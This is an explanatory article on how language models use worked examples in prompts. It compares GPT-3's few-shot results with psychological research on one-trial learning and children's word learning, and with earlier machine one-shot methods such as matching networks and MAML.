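# One-shot and few-shot learning from examples in a prompt: what language models do and do not learn

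## What one-shot and few-shot mean in a chatbot

In a chatbot, one-shot and few-shot learning mean doing a task by following worked examples supplied by the user. Someone sorting product reviews might paste in one review labelled "Positive", then a new review for the chatbot to label. This is one-shot prompting. Giving several labelled reviews is few-shot prompting, and giving an instruction without examples is zero-shot prompting. The terms are older than chatbots, and researchers in image recognition used them for systems that had only one or a few pictures of each class to work from. In a chatbot, the examples improve performance on a task without changing the numbers stored in the network. Researchers disagree about what the examples contribute and whether the result counts as learning.

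### What the model computes

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Google's *Prompt design strategies* says that a token is about four characters, so 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 words. It gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The dog jumped over the", for which a model might give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. A separate step picks one token, either the most likely or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the end of the text and the process repeats, hundreds of times for a long reply.

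In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) write the model as a function g_θ(x₀, …, x_m), where the x's are the input tokens and θ is the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which made few-shot prompting widely known.

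Training sets the weights. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the errors. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning changes the weights again through further training on chosen data, which in 2020 typically meant thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for one task. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens; OpenAI's current developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, gives a range from the low hundred thousands to a million.

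One of the GPT-3 experiments makes a convenient specimen. Brown and colleagues took common English words, pushed a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, and asked for the original word. Here is the task as three prompts, with their instruction and freshly made words:

```
ZERO-SHOT
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
w!i.n/d o,w =

ONE-SHOT
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
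g/a.r d!e,n = garden
w!i.n/d o,w =

FEW-SHOT
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
g/a.r d!e,n = garden
p,e!n c/i.l = pencil
m.a/r!k e,t = market
w!i.n/d o,w =
```

In the zero-shot case the model has only the instruction to go on when it computes probabilities for whatever follows the last equals sign. The instruction is a poor guide. The letters are already in order, and Brown and colleagues used the same sentence for four other puzzles in which letters really had changed places. The one-shot prompt adds a line in which the letters stay put and the clutter disappears, and the probabilities after the last equals sign now depend on that line too. The few-shot prompt adds more lines of the same kind. In symbols, the model computes

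P_θ(y | I, x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x),

where I is the instruction, each xᵢ is an example input with its desired output yᵢ, x is the new input and y a possible answer. K is the number of examples: 0, 1 or more. If the answer runs to several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs, each computed from everything before it. Current reasoning models first generate a stretch of working, which joins the input like any other text.

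θ is the same in all three cases. Fine-tuning on the same pairs would replace θ with new weights θ′, after which the developer could throw the examples away and compute P_θ′(y | I, x). In prompting the examples act only while they are in the input. Delete them and the model is back where it started.

### The GPT-3 definitions and scores

Brown and colleagues defined the terms most people now use. In their few-shot setting, the model receives K examples, each a context with its completion, and then one more context to complete, with no weight updates. K was typically between 10 and 100 because no more would fit into 2,048 tokens. K counts all the examples in the prompt, whereas in image classification it counts the examples per class. Their one-shot setting allows a single example plus a written description of the task. They kept it separate because people often receive tasks that way. For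 example, someone hiring workers on a crowdsourcing site will commonly show them one finished item. The zero-shot setting provides only the description, which they thought "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person asked for a table of 200-metre world records could not be sure what to put in it.

The scores are outdated and come from a model that was only pretrained, without the fine-tuning that makes chatbots follow instructions. They are still worth looking at because the effect of the examples varied so much from task to task.

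| GPT-3 test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA, questions on a passage (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (% correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing inserted symbols (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a reversed word (% correct) | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

On TriviaQA, the model had no documents to consult. The few-shot prompt contained 64 other questions with their answers, which are of almost no help in finding out which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. The facts behind the model's score of 71.2% must therefore be stored in its weights. The examples can show the form of the exercise, in which a short factual answer follows each question. With only its weights and these examples, the model beat the best fine-tuned system working without documents,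 which scored 60.5%.

The gain on CoQA is even smaller, at three and a half points of F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer, with 100 for a perfect match. In Brown and colleagues' paper, a CoQA item consists of a passage, several questions with their answers, and then the question for the model. Even the "zero-shot" prompt therefore contained examples of answers, which may be part of the reason that adding whole extra items helped so little.

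In LAMBADA, the missing text is always exactly one word, but a language model can't tell this from the passage, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises for the one-shot and few-shot runs. With one example, the model scored lower than it had with none, but with more examples it scored ten points higher than zero-shot. They suggest that the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. On reversed words, even a hundred examples did not help, although the rule is very simple.

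The paper also includes a test with invented words, borrowed from the study of how children acquire language. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of a word and asked for a sentence using it. For "Gigamuru", a type of Japanese musical instrument, the model wrote "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift" and a second sentence about playing it at home. Earlier in the prompt were four other invented words, each with a definition and a sentence, so Brown and colleagues count the test as few-shot for the kind of task and one-shot for the particular word, though calling a definition a "shot" stretches the term. For "screeg", which meant to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other", a plausible past tense in a slightly awkward sentence.

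This evidence is only suggestive. There were five completions, with no retries or omissions, and the authors assessed them only by reading them. The definition also makes the task much easier, because it identifies a "Gigamuru" as an instrument, and GPT-3 already has everything it needs about instruments, uncles and gifts from pretraining. The new part is the link between an unfamiliar string of letters and a familiar kind of thing.

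### A new task or an old one

Brown and colleagues put "learners" in their title, but they explain in a footnote that they leave open what kind of learning they mean. The method had sometimes been called "zero-shot transfer" because nobody updates the weights, even though the prompt often contained examples. They chose "meta-learning" for the whole process, in which the model builds up general skills during pretraining (the outer loop) and then adapts within a single prompt (the inner loop). "In-context learning" is their name for the inner loop alone. They write that all these terms are "intended to remain agnostic" about whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training. Later researchers call these task learning and task recognition, and have built experiments to distinguish them.

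In its section on limitations, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" returns to whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from training, and treats this as a matter of degree. At one end of the spectrum, the training text contained examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model had met the same task in another format, or has to adapt to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo". GPT-3's place on the spectrum may differ from task to task, and the paper notes that it is not clear what humans learn from scratch either. According to the paper, the ability to translate must come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using invented ones seem the most likely to be learned from scratch.

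"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that GPT-3 learned to unscramble words from the examples in its prompt, because it could rarely do these puzzles without examples and such strings are unlikely to occur in its training text, though the paper could not rule that out. The first reason is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-3 might have failed without examples because it lacked the skill, or only because the vague instruction, shared by five different puzzles, didn't make clear which skill to use. Removing stray punctuation, for example, is a fairly ordinary task for a model trained on web text. The results on reversed words also fit poorly with the claim that GPT-3 learned from the prompt, since a hundred examples of one simple pattern, under the same vague instruction, produced no skill at all. Tokens may be part of the reason, because GPT-3 received its text in chunks averaging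 about 0.7 of a word and had to break them into letters before it could solve any puzzle about letters.

### Ambiguities of usage

Writers differ on whether a one-shot or few-shot prompt includes an instruction. Brown and colleagues include one in their definition of one-shot, but their one-shot and few-shot translation prompts had none, and each example was just a sentence, an equals sign and its translation. Their zero-shot prompt asked for the translation in words, so a comparison of its score with the others reflects both the added examples and the missing instruction. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives a one-shot prompt with no instruction. It pairs "Night" with "Noche" and then gives "Morning", so the reader or model has to infer that the answer should be in Spanish.

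Google's guides disagree on whether a prompt with examples also needs instructions. The Gemini guide says developers can remove the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says to always keep clear instructions, because the model may otherwise pick up an unintended pattern. Google Cloud's sample "few-shot" prompt contains one example.

The Gemini guide also shows how examples can convey a preference that the instruction leaves out. When asked to choose the best of two explanations of how snow forms, the model picked the longer one. After the prompt included two examples in which the shorter explanation was chosen, the model picked the shorter one.

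"In-context learning" is a looser term still. Many people use it to mean few-shot prompting, but Brown and colleagues applied it to a model conditioned on an instruction, on examples, or on both. Schulhoff and colleagues do the same, and warn that "learn" is misleading because the prompt may only specify a task that the model acquired in training. OpenAI's guide puts reference material under "context", separately from examples, and describes adding it as a way to supply facts outside the training data. Pasting a router manual into a prompt changes the model's answers without changing its weights, so it counts as in-context learning in the broad sense of adaptation to anything in the prompt. It isn't few-shot prompting, because the manual doesn't pair inputs with outputs. The broad sense is more useful as long as "few-shot" keeps its narrow meaning.

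Developers now also use "one-shot" to mean getting a finished result from a single request. For example, a sample prompt in OpenAI's guide asks for "one-shot solutions" to web design, meaning a finished site. That prompt contains no examples, so it is zero-shot in the older sense.

GPT-3 took its input as a single block of text. Today's chat systems divide the input into messages with roles, and companies differ on where examples should go. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* usually puts them in the developer message, after the instructions and before any documents. The developer message sets the rules for an application and takes priority over what the user types. The page's sample prompt includes three product reviews labeled positive, neutral and negative. Another OpenAI page, *Prompting*, recommends putting task-specific examples in user messages.

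In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic emphasizes marking examples more than where they appear in the prompt. It tells developers to wrap each example in tags so that the model can distinguish it from the instructions. Anthropic has also suggested using three to five examples, far fewer than the dozens in most GPT-3 prompts.

*Prompt engineering techniques*, in Microsoft's documentation, describes a different arrangement, in which the examples are presented as earlier conversation. The developer writes a series of user messages, each followed by the desired assistant reply, and puts the real request last. These exchanges need not have taken place. Anthropic's recent models no longer accept a half-written final reply to continue, but they still accept assistant messages inserted by the developer earlier in the conversation. In each arrangement, the software joins the messages into one sequence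 of tokens, with markers for the roles, and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence.

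## Learning from a single exposure in people

Psychologists debated what a single exposure can teach long before language models existed. They first disagreed about memory. Some thought that a link between two things grows a little stronger with each repetition, while others thought that it forms all at once or not at all. Later work on how children learn words raised a different problem, because a child can respond correctly to a new word immediately and have forgotten it five minutes later.

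### Gradual or all at once

For much of the twentieth century, most learning theorists believed that learning is gradual, and they had evidence that seemed to support this view. If you plot the share of correct answers against the number of times people have studied a list, the curve climbs quickly and then flattens out. Its smoothness suggests that associations get stronger with each round of study.

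The American psychologist Edwin Guthrie disagreed. According to *Edwin Guthrie*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, he held that one pairing of a stimulus with a movement establishes the association at full strength, and that no reward is needed. He accepted that practice helps. Part of his explanation, according to the University of Idaho lecture notes *One trial contiguity theory*, was that a learner attends to only some of the many stimuli present. On this account, practice attaches the response to more cues, each in a single pairing.

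Irvin Rock published a direct test in 1957. His participants studied arbitrary pairs, then saw the first member of each pair and had to supply the second. In one experiment, according to the blog post *An ancient academic spat* (2020), the first members were single or double letters such as "A" or "HH" and the second members were small numbers. The control group repeated the same list until they got every pair right. For the experimental group, Rock replaced each pair a person had missed with a new one from a large pool.

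The two groups needed the same number of trials to reach a perfect score, as Roediger and Arnold (2012) recount in *The one-trial learning controversy and its aftermath*. If associations built up gradually, the experimental group should have been much slower, because it would have lost the strength a missed pair had gained each time a card was swapped. Rock concluded that a missed pair had gained nothing. He argued that a long list still takes repetition because people can form only a few associations per trial.

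What about the smooth curve? It turns out to be compatible with both theories. Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A fundamental property of all-or-none models*, give the two assumptions of an all-or-none model. Until the association forms, the learner guesses and is right with a constant probability p. On every trial, the association has a constant probability c of forming. The chance that a pair is still unlearned after n study trials is then (1 − c)ⁿ, and the chance of a correct answer is

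1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ.

Suppose that c, the chance of learning an unlearned pair on each trial, is one half and that guesses never succeed. The average score will be 50% after one trial, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. This is the familiar learning curve, even though no association was ever half-formed. A gradual model in which each trial closes half of the remaining gap for every pair gives exactly the same averages, so researchers have to follow individual pairs to tell the theories apart.

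In work published in 1960, William Estes let people study pairs once and then tested them twice in a row, with no further study in between. If learning is gradual, a pair that someone missed on the first test should still have some strength, and the person should sometimes get it right on the second. This rarely happened, and Estes came to the same conclusion as Rock.

Most of their colleagues were unpersuaded, and Underwood, Rehula and Keppel pressed a serious objection in 1962. Some pairs are easier than others, at least for a given person. Someone may happen to know a bus route that links "HH" with 24, for example. The pairs a person misses tend to be the hard ones, so Rock's procedure was replacing hard pairs with average ones. His experimental group may have lost partial learning and gained an easier list, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. A similar objection applies to Estes,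 since the pairs missed on a first test are also disproportionately hard.

One way to check is to give the list that an experimental participant ended up with to somebody new, who learns it by ordinary repetition. In *On Rock's one-trial learning controversy*, Breckenridge and Kooker (1969) compared three groups: a replacement group, a group who repeated an ordinary list, and a group who repeated the replacement group's final lists. As in Rock's experiment, the replacement group did not differ significantly in number of errors from the group with ordinary lists. It did differ from the group who repeated its final lists. The replacement group also differed from both other groups in how many pairs they could recall a minute later. Breckenridge and Kooker took the results as support for gradual learning.

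Their case isn't conclusive. The two repetition groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not directly prove that the selected lists were easier. The difference in recall is harder for Rock to explain. In his popular account, "Repetition and Learning" (*Scientific American*, August 1958), he presented repetition as a way to retain associations that had formed instantly. But in all three groups, Breckenridge and Kooker removed a pair once a person had got it right. The repetition groups therefore had their extra exposures before the first correct answer, when on Rock's view there was no association yet to retain.

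The controversy mostly faded after eight years without a winner. Roediger and Arnold, who sympathise with Rock and Estes, think the field dismissed them too hastily and that how associations form is still an open question. Two of the critics, Underwood and Keppel, conceded that parts of the gradual theory might be impossible to disprove. In *Tests of Acquisition and Retention Axioms for Paired-Associate Learning*, the mathematical psychologists Atkinson and Crothers fitted several all-or-none and gradual models to eight experiments. The best fit came from a model with separate short-term and long-term retention, in which a person could recall a pair correctly after one exposure but forget it before the next.

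The term "one-trial learning" predates Rock's work. Hudson used it in the title of a 1939 report on rats, and Rock and Heimer used "one-trial associative learning" in 1959. There seems to be no agreed first use of "one-shot learning", but it became a standard term in image recognition in the 2000s. Researchers in that field later compared how well people and machines learn a handwritten character from one example.

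### One encounter with "chromium"

In the best-known study of single exposure in children, *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) tested what three-year-olds would learn about a new word without being taught it. They chose "chromium" as a name for olive green. At a convenient moment, such as when setting up for snacks, a nursery teacher would take a child aside, point out two trays and ask the child to fetch "the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one."

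A child can tell from the contrast with red that "chromium" is a colour word and which tray the teacher wants. The child could even ignore the new word and bring the tray that isn't red. In a pilot with fourteen children, however, most asked for confirmation, and some repeated an approximation of the word.

The main study had 19 children aged between three years and three years ten months. About half knew at least nine colour words, and the rest knew four or fewer. Carey and Bartlett first checked what each child called olive, mixing in other activities to disguise their interest in colour. About a week later, the child heard the teacher say "chromium". After another seven to ten days, a researcher tested the child in a setting quite unlike the first. Ten weeks later, the children encountered the word twice more and then took another round of tests.

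In one test, the child saw nine colours and had to point to the chromium one. Eight of the 19 children chose olive after the single encounter, but so did six of the 20 children in a control group who had never heard the word, probably because olive was the odd one out. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and it was only borderline after the further encounters.

In another test, children judged whether various words named colours, including "chromium" and an invented word, "tearval". Only eight children understood the task the first time, and four of them accepted "chromium" while rejecting "tearval". Random guessing would produce that pair of answers a quarter of the time, or in about two of the eight children. The test had no control group. Perhaps the most striking result of the single encounter was that one child, shown olive a week later, called it "crum".

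Carey and Bartlett concluded that about half the children had learned something from one experience with the word, though what they learned varied a great deal. Some seemed to know that "chromium" was a colour without knowing which. Two treated it as another word for green. Others apparently understood that olive had its own name but couldn't produce it; when asked to name the colour, one said "I forgot". Eight children showed no learning even by the end, and only one had everything right.

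The term "fast mapping" comes from this work. Carey and Bartlett used it for the process in which a child, on the first encounter or first few encounters with a new word, sets up an entry for it with a small fraction of the information that full knowledge requires. They called the much slower phase that follows "extended mapping", and many children in the pilot had not completed it after four months. Many later accounts kept fast mapping but dropped extended mapping. Swingley points out that fast mapping became central to developmental psychology's explanation of how children learn correct meanings so easily, although fewer than one in ten of the children exposed to "chromium" appeared to have linked the word to olive green.

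### Choosing the right object and keeping the word

Later experiments gave children an easier task than the chromium one, and in some of them retention was much better. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom taught three- and four-year-olds and adults that one of several unfamiliar objects was called a "koba". They tested people immediately, after a week or after a month. Even after a month, the children picked out the koba well above chance.

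Markson and Bloom mainly wanted to know whether children have a special ability to learn words. So they also told the participants that one object was a present from the experimenter's uncle, and the children remembered this about as well as they remembered the name. They were much worse at remembering which object had a sticker put on it. The ability therefore extended beyond words, but not to everything a child sees once. This fits the field's later move, at least as Samuelson and McMurray describe it in *What does it take to learn a word*, away from constraints specific to language and towards general processes working on richly structured input.

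Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson got a very different result in 2008. They showed two-year-olds a few objects at a time, some familiar and one new, and asked for one by an unfamiliar name. The toddlers were excellent at choosing the new object, since a child who knows what a cup and a car are called can work out that the unfamiliar name belongs to the remaining object. After a five-minute break, Horst and Samuelson asked for the same objects by their new names, but this time the alternatives were other new objects the toddlers had recently seen. The toddlers mostly failed. They retained some of the names only when the experimenter had also singled out the object and named it directly.

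The two studies don't contradict each other. Horst and Samuelson's children were younger and had to keep several names apart, while Markson and Bloom's had only one to learn. The teaching also differed. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, class Markson and Bloom's experiment with those in which the right object is the only one present when the child hears its name. The child doesn't have to work out which object the name refers to, and attends to the right one from the start.

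Horst and Samuelson's result shows that a correct choice doesn't prove a child has learned a word. When a toddler hands over the right object, the scene contains familiar things that can be eliminated, which may leave only one candidate. The test five minutes later removes this help and measures what the child has retained. Similarly, every child in the chromium study could have fetched the tray without learning anything. If learning has to leave something lasting, these successes alone don't count as learning. A language model answering a few-shot prompt is always in the position of the child making the initial choice, with the examples still in front of it.

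### What makes one exposure enough

A single exposure can work only if the learner already knows a good deal. Carey and Bartlett expected children with large colour vocabularies to do better with "chromium", but found no effect. They compared this with a dissertation by Mabel Rice, also from 1978, on eleven children of about the same age who knew no colour words. These children needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" when asked the colour of a red object, and another 52 for "green". Four of them still could not tell the two apart after 1,000 trials spread over several weeks, and the others took an average of 430 trials to learn to do so.

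Carey and Bartlett inferred that knowing one or two colour words helps a child learn a new one as much as knowing nine does, but that the child needs at least one. This is plausible because a child who knows "red" has already learned that words can refer to colours, which is the hard part. But the comparison with Rice's study is loose. Rice required children to say the right word reliably, which is much harder than pointing to olive once, and three-year-olds who know no colour words may differ from their classmates in other ways.

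Even a child who knows what kind of word to expect must still work out which of its possible meanings is right. Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001) ask how children do this, given that they ordinarily know about 10,000 words by the age of five. If someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal.

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed adults and preschool children one or three examples of a new word and asked them to pick out the other things it applied to. After one Dalmatian, people were unsure how broadly the word applied and often included other dogs. After three Dalmatians, they mostly kept to Dalmatians. After three dogs of different breeds, they included dogs in general, and after three different kinds of animal, they included animals in general.

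All three Dalmatians are consistent with "dog", so a learner who merely ruled out meanings that didn't fit would be no wiser after the third than after the first. Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation is that the learner notices a suspicious coincidence. If the examples are random draws from the things a word covers, then a meaning h that covers |h| things gives any particular set of n examples a probability of

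(1 / |h|)ⁿ.

Smaller meanings get more credit for examples that fit, and the advantage grows with each one. Say there are 20 dogs around, of which two are Dalmatians. One Dalmatian favours the narrow meaning over "dog" by a factor of 10, and three favour it by a factor of 1,000. (Strictly, this allows the same dog to turn up twice.)

The learner's conclusion also depends on what they thought likely beforehand, which Bayes' rule combines with these factors. People tend to expect a new word to name a mid-level category such as "dog", and a factor of 1,000 can outweigh that preference much more easily than a factor of 10. The learner must also have the categories already. To restrict "fep" to Dalmatians, a person must be able to see what Dalmatians have in common.

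The calculation also depends on how the speaker got the examples. If the person saying "fep" has only their own three Dalmatians to point at, the third one is no evidence against "fep" meaning "dog".

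## One-shot learning in machines before chatbots

People can learn the word "fep" from three Dalmatians only because of what they already know. To make machines learn from one example, computer scientists had to supply prior knowledge too. Some built it in by hand, and some extracted it from other categories. Others trained networks on thousands of small learning problems, an approach that led to GPT-3.

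### Plurals from four nouns

An early use of the phrase "one-shot learning" appears in Yip and Sussman's *Sparse Representations for Fast, One-Shot Learning* (1997), which describes a program that learns English plurals and past tenses from the sounds of words. They used the phrase loosely, since their abstract refers to "one-shot learning from a few examples". From cat/cats, dog/dogs, duck/ducks and gun/guns, mixed with go/went, the program learned that a plural ends in an "s" sound after a voiceless sound such as "k" and in a "z" sound after a voiced one such as "g". After learning from 20 regular verbs, it got more than 90% of 500 other past tenses right. Eventually it missed only "depict", which it mistook for a past tense because the word ends in the same sounds as "picked".

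The program learned quickly because of how Yip and Sussman represented speech. They coded each sound as 14 yes-or-no features that linguists had already worked out, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. English uses only about 40 of the thousands of possible combinations, so a simple rule can separate the sounds that take "s" from those that take "z". Yip and Sussman also built in the assumption that each noun has just one plural. Given "cats" with an "s", the program could count "cat" plus "z" as a mistake and learn from that too.

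### A category from one photograph

Nobody had such a compact description of photographs. In the early 2000s, vision systems typically needed thousands of pictures to learn one category. Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona (2003) suggested in *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* that people need fewer because they reuse experience. Someone who has never seen an ocelot has seen cats, dogs, chairs and grand pianos, and knows roughly how much the members of a category vary.

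Their system describes a category by four parts, which for a face might include the eyes and nose. It stores the parts' relative positions, their appearance, and how much both can vary. This takes 107 numbers, written together as θ, which is far too many to estimate from one picture. Fei-Fei and her colleagues therefore began with three categories for which they had hundreds of pictures, and fitted ten models to each. They then fitted a probability distribution to the 30 resulting values of θ and used it as the prior, p(θ). Models fitted to random clutter have values of θ in a different region, so the prior steers learning towards descriptions of coherent objects.

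When training pictures T of a new category arrive, Bayes' rule updates the prior:

p(θ | T) ∝ p(T | θ) p(θ).

To decide whether a new picture I shows the object, the system computes the ratio

R = ∫ p(I | θ) p(θ | T) dθ / p(I | clutter)

and answers yes if R is above a threshold. The integral averages over every possible description, weighted by how plausible the training pictures have made it. The averaging matters because many descriptions fit a single picture about equally well. In a longer paper, Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona (2006), in *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, gave the same prior to a method that picks the single best θ, and it did worse when examples were few.

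The prior for faces came from pictures of motorbikes, airplanes and spotted cats. With no pictures of faces, the system told faces from clutter at chance level, 50%. With one picture, it was right 82% of the time on average. The standard method, which had no prior, could not produce a model from a single picture. This is an unusually clear case of a system learning from one example, because neither the prior nor the picture was enough alone.

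Results on a larger set of 101 categories were much weaker. After one picture of a mayfly, the system had a 42% error rate at telling mayflies from clutter. By 15 pictures, the standard method had roughly caught up on this kind of yes-or-no test. When the system had to choose among all 101 categories, it was right 10.4% of the time after three pictures of each and 17.7% after 15, against about 1% for guessing. Fei-Fei and colleagues called the implementation "just a toy" and suspected that their prior, drawn from only three categories, was too simple.

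"Zero-shot" was coined by analogy with "one-shot". Two papers in 2008 addressed classes for which a system had no training examples, under the names "dataless classification" and "zero-data learning". Mark Palatucci and colleagues called the problem "zero-shot learning" in 2009, and that became the usual name. Without examples, the system needs another source of information, such as a description. For example, a system that can recognise horses may be able to identify a zebra given the description that zebras look like striped horses. The instruction in a zero-shot prompt serves much the same purpose as that description.

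### Omniglot

A direct comparison between people and machines needed a task that was new to both, so *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used handwriting. Its dataset, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the classification test, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet, so guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

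People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and could probably do better, since they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Lake and his colleagues' own model was wrong 3.3% of the time. It represents a character as a small program for moving a pen, with strokes built from simpler movements and positioned relative to one another. Given a drawing, the model searches for programs that could have produced it, then checks how well those programs, with some allowance for variation in handwriting, could also have produced each of the 20 candidates. The model was trained on 30 other alphabets, from which it learned which movements are common and how much people's writing varies. Its error rate rose to 11.0% when Lake and his colleagues removed part of this learned knowledge, and to 14.0% when they instead restricted the model to a single stroke per character.

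They also tested neural networks. Four years later, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) added a prototypical network to the comparison, a newer design trained specifically to learn from few examples. The table gives error rates on the original test. Where there are two figures, each comes from a different set of five background alphabets.

| Learner | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
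|---|---|---|
| People, with their ordinary experience | 4.5% | |
| Pen-program model | 3.3% | 4.3%, 4.0% |
| Siamese network, trained to judge whether two images match | 8.0% | |
| Standard image network | 13.5% | 24.0%, 22.3% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.8%, 29.3% |

With only five alphabets to learn from, the pen-program model barely got worse, while the two networks with results in both columns made far more errors. But the model's designers had built in the fact that characters come from pen strokes, and they trained it on recordings of people drawing as well as on images, while the networks had only the images. People know about pens too, so this advantage isn't unreasonable, but the gap is better evidence for the value of a suitable prior than for any limit on what networks can learn.

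### Episodes and matching networks

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, used a form of test that became standard, called N-way K-shot classification. The system gets K labelled examples of each of N classes that it did not see in training. These make up the support set. It must then label new items, known as queries, from the same classes. Here is a 5-way 1-shot problem, with printed letters standing in for drawings:

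```
SUPPORT SET
ψ = A
ξ = B
λ = C
ω = D
δ = E

QUERY
λ, in someone else's handwriting = ?
```

The answer is C, and guessing would be right one time in five. A 5-way 5-shot problem has 25 examples.

Vinyals and his colleagues also trained their network on problems of this form, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". Training runs through a long series of episodes. In each one, the software picks a few classes, draws a support set and some queries from them, and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable. Averaged over episodes, training maximises

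log P_θ(y | x, S),

where x is a query, y its correct label and S the support set. A language model answering a few-shot prompt computes a probability of the same form, with the examples in the prompt as S. Since the classes keep changing, memorising particular characters is of limited use. The network has to get better at comparing characters in general.

To label a query, a matching network takes a weighted vote over the examples:

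ŷ = Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ.

Each example xᵢ votes for its own label yᵢ, and its vote counts for more the more it resembles the query. In the simplest version, the weights are

a(x, xᵢ) = exp(c(f(x), g(xᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(c(f(x), g(xⱼ))).

Here f and g are neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and c measures how similar two lists are, from −1 to 1. The division makes the weights add up to one. Suppose the query's similarity is 0.9 to the example of C and 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3 to the other four. C then gets about 38% of the vote and the runner-up 19%, so the network answers C. With several examples per class, the network adds up the votes for each label. Vinyals and his colleagues call this weighting an attention mechanism. A related operation, also called attention, is central to the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses.

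Matching networks were right 98.1% of the time on 5-way 1-shot problems from Omniglot and 93.8% of the time on 20-way ones. Comparing raw pixels gave 41.7% and 26.7%. Photographs were much harder. On a set of small colour photographs, the best version without fine-tuning scored 44.2% on 5-way 1-shot problems, where guessing gives 20%.

The Omniglot scores look close to human, but they come from an easier version of the original test. Vinyals and his colleagues mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same one. They also trained on more characters, and made still more by rotating each one. In the 2019 review by Lake and colleagues, the prototypical network in the table had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier 20-way test and 13.7% on the original.

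Success also depends on new tasks resembling the training tasks. Vinyals and colleagues warn that their method will fail if the two differ too much. In one of their comparisons, they used a standard image classifier to match each query to the example with the most similar features. It scored 87.6% on 5-way 1-shot problems with randomly chosen new classes, but only 59.8% on dogs after training without any dogs. Part of the drop must come from dogs looking alike, but a network that was never trained to tell breeds apart may also not have learned the features that distinguish them.

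### Learning by changing the weights

A matching network's weights stay the same when it gets a new support set. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, took the opposite approach with a method known as MAML. It looks for starting weights from which a small amount of ordinary training on a new task will work well. In the simplest version, the network takes one step of gradient descent, which means that its weights move a little in the direction that most reduces its error on the examples:

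θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ).

L(θ) is the error with weights θ, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the step size. MAML repeats this for many training tasks, measures the error of each adapted network θ′ on fresh examples from the same task, and adjusts the starting weights θ to reduce the total error. Finn and colleagues write that the method in effect trains a model "to be easy to fine-tune".

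Once MAML has adapted to the five letters above, a user could delete the five drawings and the network could still label new drawings. A matching network needs to keep its support set because it chooses its labels from that set, much as a chatbot given a few-shot prompt relies on the examples in the prompt.

The two methods had similar scores. On the easier 20-way version of Omniglot, the error rate was 6.2% for matching networks and 4.2% for MAML. Doing well on a new task after one example per class therefore doesn't show whether a system's weights have changed.

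### Learning procedures inside a fixed network

The designers of matching networks decided how the network would use its examples, and training only improved the comparison. An older line of research, generally called meta-learning or learning to learn, left more to training. It goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis. Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to learn the rule by which a network changes its connections, though the connections still changed whenever the network learned something.

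In *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn* (1990), Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued that a network can learn without changing its weights. They considered recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. At each step, such a network computes a set of numbers called activations and feeds some of them into the next step. A learning algorithm uses its current estimates and a new example to compute better estimates. This is a computation like any other, so a recurrent network can carry it out, with the estimates held in its activations. The weights specify how to update the estimates, and can stay fixed while the estimates change.

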